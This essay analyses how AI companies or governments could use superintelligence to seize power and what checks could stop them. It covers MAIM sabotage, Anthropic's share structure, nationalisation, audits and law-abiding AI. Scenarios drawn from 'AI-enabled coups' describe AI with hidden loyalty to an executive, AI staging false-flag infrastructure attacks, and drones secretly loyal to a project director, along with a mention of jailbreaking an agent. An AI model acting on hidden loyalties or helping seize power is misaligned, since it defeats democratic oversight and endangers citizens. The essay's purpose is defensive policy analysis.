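Foreign governments have more to fear from the leading company than its suppliers do, and less to lose by stopping it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would attack any project that seemed about to give one state control over the others, and it sets out a plan to deter such projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and later joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence, the kind of project the plan is meant to deter.

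The argument starts from the position of a rival state. A country that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and has every other country at its mercy if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and they have the means. They can begin by spying, which at most companies requires only an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the office chat program Slack. They can then bribe or blackmail insiders, or hack the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, they can openly attack the cooling and power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.

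The project would be hard to defend. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Since every state knows this, none should expect its own bid to succeed, so none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on which attacks would follow which provocations, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities.

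A state that uses nuclear weapons to deter an enemy can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a state relying on sabotage has to notice the danger and act before its rival's project succeeds. A company might start an intelligence explosion by moving existing chips from serving customers to research, without any new buildings. Spies might learn of that decision, but they would have to understand what it meant and persuade their leaders to act within weeks. Meanwhile, the leading company's AI would be getting better at keeping hackers out.

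Nobody has said where the red line is either, and a company can't be deterred by a line it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish ordinary AI services from "destabilizing" projects, and their main example of the latter is AI research that runs without people. But AI research has been automated gradually. METR's best estimate is that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI has put a model on sale that meets the company's own threshold for self-improvement. China's leaders haven't said whether they would attack if progress reached three times the old pace, or ten times.

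Secret sabotage has a similar weakness. Training runs often go wrong by accident, which makes hacking harder to detect. But if the victim blames a software bug, it won't learn that rivals will stop it, and it will try again. Open attacks make the threat clearer but are more likely to start a war. A government might also mistake spying for the first stage of a larger attack and retaliate.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* give its case little support. It mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both rivals got the bomb. States have attacked weaker countries' programmes, but usually only delayed them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's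 uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Delaying an AI project might be more useful, if it let others catch up. But the record suggests that states are much more willing to attack Iran than a nuclear power, and the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

### When the bidder is a company

MAIM is a theory about states, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that corporations fund most of the projects that aim at superintelligence. The milder kinds of sabotage would probably work at least as well against a company, because it has commercial offices, many outside suppliers and no army to strike back with.

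Harsher measures make much less sense. If a foreign state fired a missile at a data centre in Virginia, it would be attacking the United States, even if the company inside was about to overthrow the US government. The strike might start a war between two states that the company threatened.

China also might not know whether a bid for dominance came from an American company or from the US government, particularly if the company sold AI to the Pentagon. American denials would do little to convince it. This gives Washington a reason to control its companies early, since the United States could be attacked over a bid its government had never approved. MAIM is more useful here as a warning to the home government than as a substitute for that government's control of its companies.

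A foreign government that recognised a company's plot could warn the company's home government. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, Western governments applied pressure, and South Africa abandoned the site. The two superpowers were enemies, but neither wanted another nuclear state, and the Americans could check the claim. A home government would find it harder to check a claim about what a company's AI was doing inside a data centre, unless it could send in inspectors.

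The foreign state might also prefer to stay silent, because a power struggle between the US government and an American company could paralyse its rival for months. The company might offer it good terms in exchange for help. Amadori and colleagues remark that even a state that wins an AI race may not stay stable internally. Its rivals could decide to wait for instability instead of risking an attack.

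### What nuclear weapons can and cannot deter

Nuclear weapons mainly deter other states from nuclear attack and from invasions that threaten a country's survival. They have often failed to deter lesser attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although many people already believed Israel had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. A company that made a nuclear power dependent on its AI, or stole that country's secrets, would be doing something much less drastic than any of these attacks.

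Deterrence also works by threatening something the enemy values, and a company has no cities or population of its own. Its data centres and executives are mostly in its home state, which can't sensibly use a nuclear weapon on its own territory and could send the police instead. Other nuclear powers could threaten the same places only by threatening the home state. Nuclear weapons therefore give the US government almost no protection against an American company, but they give Russia and China some protection against whoever ends up running the United States.

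If a company captured its home state, it would have territory to lose, so ordinary deterrence would apply to it. It might also control the state's nuclear weapons. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear launch, and for about three days outsiders couldn't be sure who controlled the world's largest arsenal. A corporate takeover in Washington would cause the same alarm in Moscow and Beijing, and both governments might put their own forces on alert.

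A company that wanted to dominate nuclear powers would have to make their nuclear weapons useless. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly", as distinct from "subnuclear dominance", in which a country could defeat others by means such as cyberattacks but their nuclear weapons would still work. AI might create a monopoly by finding submarines in a "transparent ocean", tracking every mobile missile launcher, or running a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects the military advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

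Specialists in nuclear strategy disagree about how close anyone is to being able to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making arsenals easier to destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would give any leader enough confidence to try, since the other side can hide its weapons better or build more of them.

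Simple arithmetic supports the doubters. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, and it couldn't rehearse the attack. One missile that got through could kill a million people. A superintelligence might achieve that accuracy, but it would need sensors and interceptors all over the world, which take time to build and are hard to hide. The calculation assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', but an attack on the command system could disable many at once.

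### Small states

A company could overpower a small state long before it could threaten a nuclear power. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard and about 50 men overthrew the president of the Comoros, an island country in the Indian Ocean. About 20 countries have no army.

In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti hacked the government of Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. The gang broke into the finance ministry and then other agencies, and tax and customs systems went down for weeks. The new president declared a national emergency, and Conti doubled its ransom demand to $20 million and announced that it meant to overthrow the government. Costa Rica refused to pay, got help from abroad and kept its government. Conti had little or no AI, and a company with superintelligence could do far more damage for far longer.

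Small states survive mostly because larger ones would object to their conquest. Iraq occupied Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. When Denard staged another coup in the Comoros in 1995, France sent about 600 soldiers, and he surrendered within a week of seizing power. A company that openly conquered a small country would also alert every large one to the threat. But this protection depends on a larger state being able and willing to act, and a state whose army ran on the company's AI might be neither.

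## Would it be safer for the government to control the company?

A government that fears acting too late could take control of an AI company before any crisis. Three American writers argued about this in March 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Noah Smith and Ben Thompson thought the state had to prevail over the company, while Dean Ball thought the state's behaviour was the greater danger.

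### Smith and Thompson: the state has to win

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist and blogger Smith argues that a government needs a monopoly on force, because it can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. He says this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Many people in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and Smith thinks any state will try to seize control of it once that looks likely. In his view, if Anthropic alone had an obedient superintelligence, Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted the title. If several companies had one each, their chief executives would rule as warlords. Smith, who is a friend of Amodei's, advises Anthropic to submit to the government.

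Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, accepts that Anthropic's concerns are legitimate, but he objects to Amodei, whom nobody elected, limiting what an elected president's military may do. Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replies that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and dictated terms to the military, the United States would have had good reason to destroy it. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, he says the only options are for Anthropic to accept "a subservient position relative to the U.S. government" or for the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

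Both arguments are about the future, since Thompson agrees that current models don't rival the US military. Both also prove less than they seem to, because a state can keep its monopoly on force while letting companies make weapons, as long as they can't use them without permission. Lockheed Martin builds the Trident missile, but this doesn't let it rule the United States, because it has no submarines or crews to launch one. Smith's principle therefore requires that no company be able to use superintelligence against the state, and government ownership is only one way to achieve that.

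### Ball: the state is the greater threat

Ball worked in the Trump administration in 2025. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he concedes that the Pentagon had a point, because Anthropic's limits looked more like policy than technical warnings, and policy should come from Congress. But military contracts often restrict how the buyer can use a product. A jet's warranty may not cover flights above a certain altitude, and Starlink's terms may exclude certain countries. The administration had also reviewed and accepted Anthropic's limits in July 2025.

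If officials had changed their minds, they could have cancelled the contract and told other contractors to refuse such terms from their suppliers. Ball calls Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors an attempt at "corporate murder". He compares it to the military demanding everyone's Google searches and blacklisting Google if it refused. He argues that private property means very little if the state can ruin anyone who declines its terms. He also warns against equating democratic control of AI with government control.

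Ball is convincing about 2026, when the Pentagon could buy from another company. But he believes that AI is advancing very quickly, and he doesn't explain what a government should do about a company whose AI could defeat it. Thompson appeals to elections, but winning one doesn't entitle a president to do anything he likes, and one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow was mass surveillance of voters.

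The blogger sergey, in *Questioning Power*, thinks Thompson is right about the present. The government could send armed officers to San Francisco and paralyse Anthropic for three years, and by the time a court ruled this illegal, the company would have dropped out of the race. But sergey expects companies to keep gaining on governments, because voters can respond to change only every four years. If so, a government that wants control has a reason to take it early, before it can prove that control is necessary.

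### Amodei: a false choice

In August, Amodei called the choice between concentrating and distributing AI a false one. He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect weak people better than a mob does. He argued that good institutions "vest power in ideas rather than people". He said Anthropic favours rules that burden the leading companies more than their challengers. California's AI safety law, for example, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's preferred version of the letter on pacing AI development would slow only the best models, which would also shrink the leader's lead.

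Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares leading models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under its proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. None of them would cover an AI that is too obedient to its owner. The essay warns elsewhere of "a surprise seizure of power", but the government could block models only for the four listed risks, so it might have to approve a model with a secret loyalty to its maker.

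In a September interview, Amodei said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that "the government and the public" needed a stake in it (quoted in Rupar, 2026). He suggested joint governance rather than government control alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026). Critics doubt how much the public would get to decide. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points out that nobody voted for the race to build machines that replace people, and thinks voters would reject it if asked. Joint governance as Amodei describes it would let the public influence how companies build superintelligence, but probably not whether they build it.

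### Nationalisation and the head of state

Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or control of a company, would greatly reduce the risk that a chief executive uses AI against the government. But it would also give control of the AI to a president, who already commands the army and has legal authority, both of which a chief executive trying to seize power would lack.

Elected presidents have tried to seize more power before. In April 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress and dismissed many judges. The army backed him, and he stayed in office until 2000. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he hadn't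 done it. An army of robots trained to obey the president would probably have carried out that order.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the think tank Forethought name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. They don't rank the three overall, but they think company executives pose the greatest risk of building secret loyalties into AI, because executives control how it is trained. A head of state could seek the AI's loyalty more openly, because as commander-in-chief he has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI obey him. In a war, few people would want to delay its deployment by arguing about when it should disobey.

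In one of their scenarios, a president moves all advanced AI development into a new agency, citing national security. He keeps the best models for himself and uses them to win landslide elections and find legal grounds for prosecuting opponents. His AI then attacks the country's infrastructure and makes the attack look foreign, which gives him an excuse to claim emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can stop him.

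In another scenario, nationalisation fails to protect even the president. The government merges the country's AI work into "Project Prometheus" and appoints a director, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and it makes the military's drones and tanks secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves's robots surround the White House. The director of a nationalised project could have the same opportunities to seize power as a chief executive.

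A single national project would also have no rivals able to inspect its AI, and every government department would depend on the same supplier. With no competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project will be more powerful if it relies less on outsiders. A government project could requisition chips and electricity, so it might need outsiders even less than a company would.

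Nationalisation could end the race between American companies, pay for more safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the models. Davidson and his co-authors accept these advantages, but they would avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary. If the government did create one, they would prefer a partnership with private companies to outright nationalisation, and they would want Congress, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

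Smith's comparison with nuclear weapons makes state ownership look safer than it would be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the material for American bombs government property, and only the president can order a nuclear strike. Americans have tolerated this partly because nuclear weapons can't help a president arrest judges or win elections, but AI could help with both. As long as soldiers and officials are human, an elected president with a limited term is probably a safer owner than a chief executive voters can't remove. That advantage would shrink as machines replaced the people who could refuse the president's orders.

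### Who can overrule the chief executive today?

Anthropic's share filing of 26 October 2026 divides control between its founders and a trust. The seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, belong to Founder LLC, which owns a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry too few votes to overrule the founders.

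The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. On paper, the trustees can therefore remove him even if all seven founders object.

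The trustees would first have to know that something was wrong, and they don't run the company from day to day. Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that she also sits on the board's nominating and governance committee, which doesn't have to be independent because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Fortune's October 2026 report on the filing adds that the trust's power can be amended, and that the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile buyer but wouldn't restrain the people already in charge.

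OpenAI's board also had the power to fire its chief executive, but Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 didn't last. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft and venture capitalists joined the employees in pressing for his return. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board afterward. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, but nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from its management, though they have never tested their power by trying to remove Amodei.

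Other companies have fewer checks of this kind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's recent share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people. Seven people are a better check than one, but these seven have worked together for years and two of them are siblings. A chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI would need three allies to control the founders' vote, and he might not need a vote if he could act in secret.

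Automation could also make it harder to enforce a dismissal. A board that fires a chief executive has to lock him out of the computers, or AI that obeys him personally might keep following his orders. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends security that works even against the most senior executives. Several people would have to approve any use of a model that lacks safeguards, and separate human teams would control different stages of its development.

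### Shares for the public

Several measures would leave the company in private hands but make it harder for either its chief executive or the government to misuse the AI.

| Measure | Route it would mainly block | Who would check | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shareholding | None directly | Financial regulators | Issue shares with few or no votes |
| Outside audits | Secret loyalty | Independent auditors | Give them false or incomplete records |
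| AI that obeys the law | Secret loyalty, private army | Auditors of the AI's training | Retrain the AI or change the law |
| Duty to sell internal models | Private army, cyberattack | Inspectors of the company's chips | Hide a model or charge too much for it |
| Several military suppliers | Secret loyalty, dependence on one company | Military buyers | Design all the weapons with one company's AI |

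Public shareholdings would do the least to prevent a takeover. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A tenth of Anthropic was worth about $130 billion, or roughly $380 per American, at the end of its first day of trading, but under Anthropic's share structure it would give the public less than a tenth of the votes.

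The government can get more control over a company without owning much of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A similar share in an AI company could let the government stop it from building robot factories. But officials would have to hear about the plan first, and a president could use the veto to extract favours.

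Public shares better address a different danger, that automation leaves citizens without income or influence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that existing capital accounts for citizens can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies. A share of the profits would help people who lost their jobs, but it could also make them less willing to restrain the company, as owning East India Company shares did for many British MPs.

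### Outside audits

Audits could do more to stop a secret loyalty, provided the auditors saw enough. Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to have the model, the data and code used to train it, and a history of changes to the code. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short string of characters calculated from the model's file that changes if the file is altered. Several organisations could keep copies of the fingerprint and use them to check that the company is running the same model the auditors inspected. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

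So far, the White House has asked for something much less detailed. On 3 December 2026 it said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before they know what those auditors have to check. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Either the companies or the president could abandon the commitments without a vote in Congress.

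An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling most other services to the companies they audit. A similar board for AI auditors would help, unless its inspectors had to use the AI of the company under investigation because no other AI was good enough.

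### AI that obeys the law

Cotra proposes that AI must obey the law instead of its maker. To support this rule, she uses her Planned Obsolescence post to call for internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly retraining the AI. A law-abiding AI would refuse to hack the army or build illegal weapons, but it might still design a robot factory, because that is legal.

The law also has gaps. Davidson and his co-authors note that giving an AI a hidden loyalty may not be illegal in itself, so rules would have to ban it separately. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court might each claim to be acting lawfully, and the AI would have to decide which to obey. Training it to refuse every doubtful order would make it less useful, which would give its owner an excuse to loosen the rules.

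An AI that obeys the law also gives great power to whoever can change the law. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out many of their opponents. An AI trained only to follow German law might have helped Hitler from then on. For this reason, Davidson and his co-authors consider banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, and giving humans an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. They would also split command of the machines, so that large operations need the approval of several people. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation.

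A company might easily evade such training. Engineers often train a model a little further for their research, and any of these runs could remove the model's tendency to obey the law. Auditors who inspected only the version on sale would miss this, so they would also need to see what the company was training and running internally.

### A duty to sell every model

Cotra's other rule would require companies to sell any model they use themselves. This is aimed at reducing the lead that a company would need to build a private army or hack the state's weapons.

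Smith's essay contains a serious objection to requiring a company to sell its best model to anyone. He fears companies are already giving everyone a weapon, and imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent past its safeguards and uses it to order a deadly virus from a laboratory. The requirement would make this more likely. The company could sell a version with safeguards, but that would bring back the gap between the AI it uses and the AI its customers get.

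*AI-enabled coups* recommends a compromise that depends on what the AI can do. Companies would share AI that is skilled at strategy widely, and AI that is skilled at hacking first with those who protect important systems. Several government bodies would supervise military research, while employees and auditors would have access to the AI that does AI research. This is safer than selling everything to everyone, but officials would have to decide who gets what. In June 2026 officials barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, so a government could easily block the sales that Cotra's rule would require.

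A company could also technically comply with the rule while defeating its purpose. It could sell the model at a very high price, or offer it to everyone but reserve nine-tenths of its chips for itself. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how the company used its chips as well as which models it sold.

### Several military suppliers

Buying military AI from several companies would keep a government from depending on any one of them, and the government could start without a new law. The companies would have to be independent of one another at every stage, including design. Five weapons makers would offer little protection if they all used Claude to design their drones. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want different companies' AI to design and control the weapons, with no company supplying enough weapons to carry out a coup.

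That limit may be hard to set. With ten equal suppliers, each would provide a tenth of the machines, which Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The other machines would therefore need some way to defend the government. But instructing them to fight during a constitutional crisis is also dangerous, because a president could use those instructions against legitimate opponents. Giving the final decision to several human commanders, each with a separate group of machines, seems safer than leaving it to the AI.

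Using several suppliers does little to restrain a president who commands all of them. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that companies write limits into their government contracts, because the government can't change a contract alone. It also suggests that many leaders may seize power only if they see an easy opportunity, so even rules that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts. But Anthropic's two bans were contract limits of this kind, and the Pentagon responded by turning to other suppliers. Such limits would bind a president only if every capable company insisted on them or Congress made them law.
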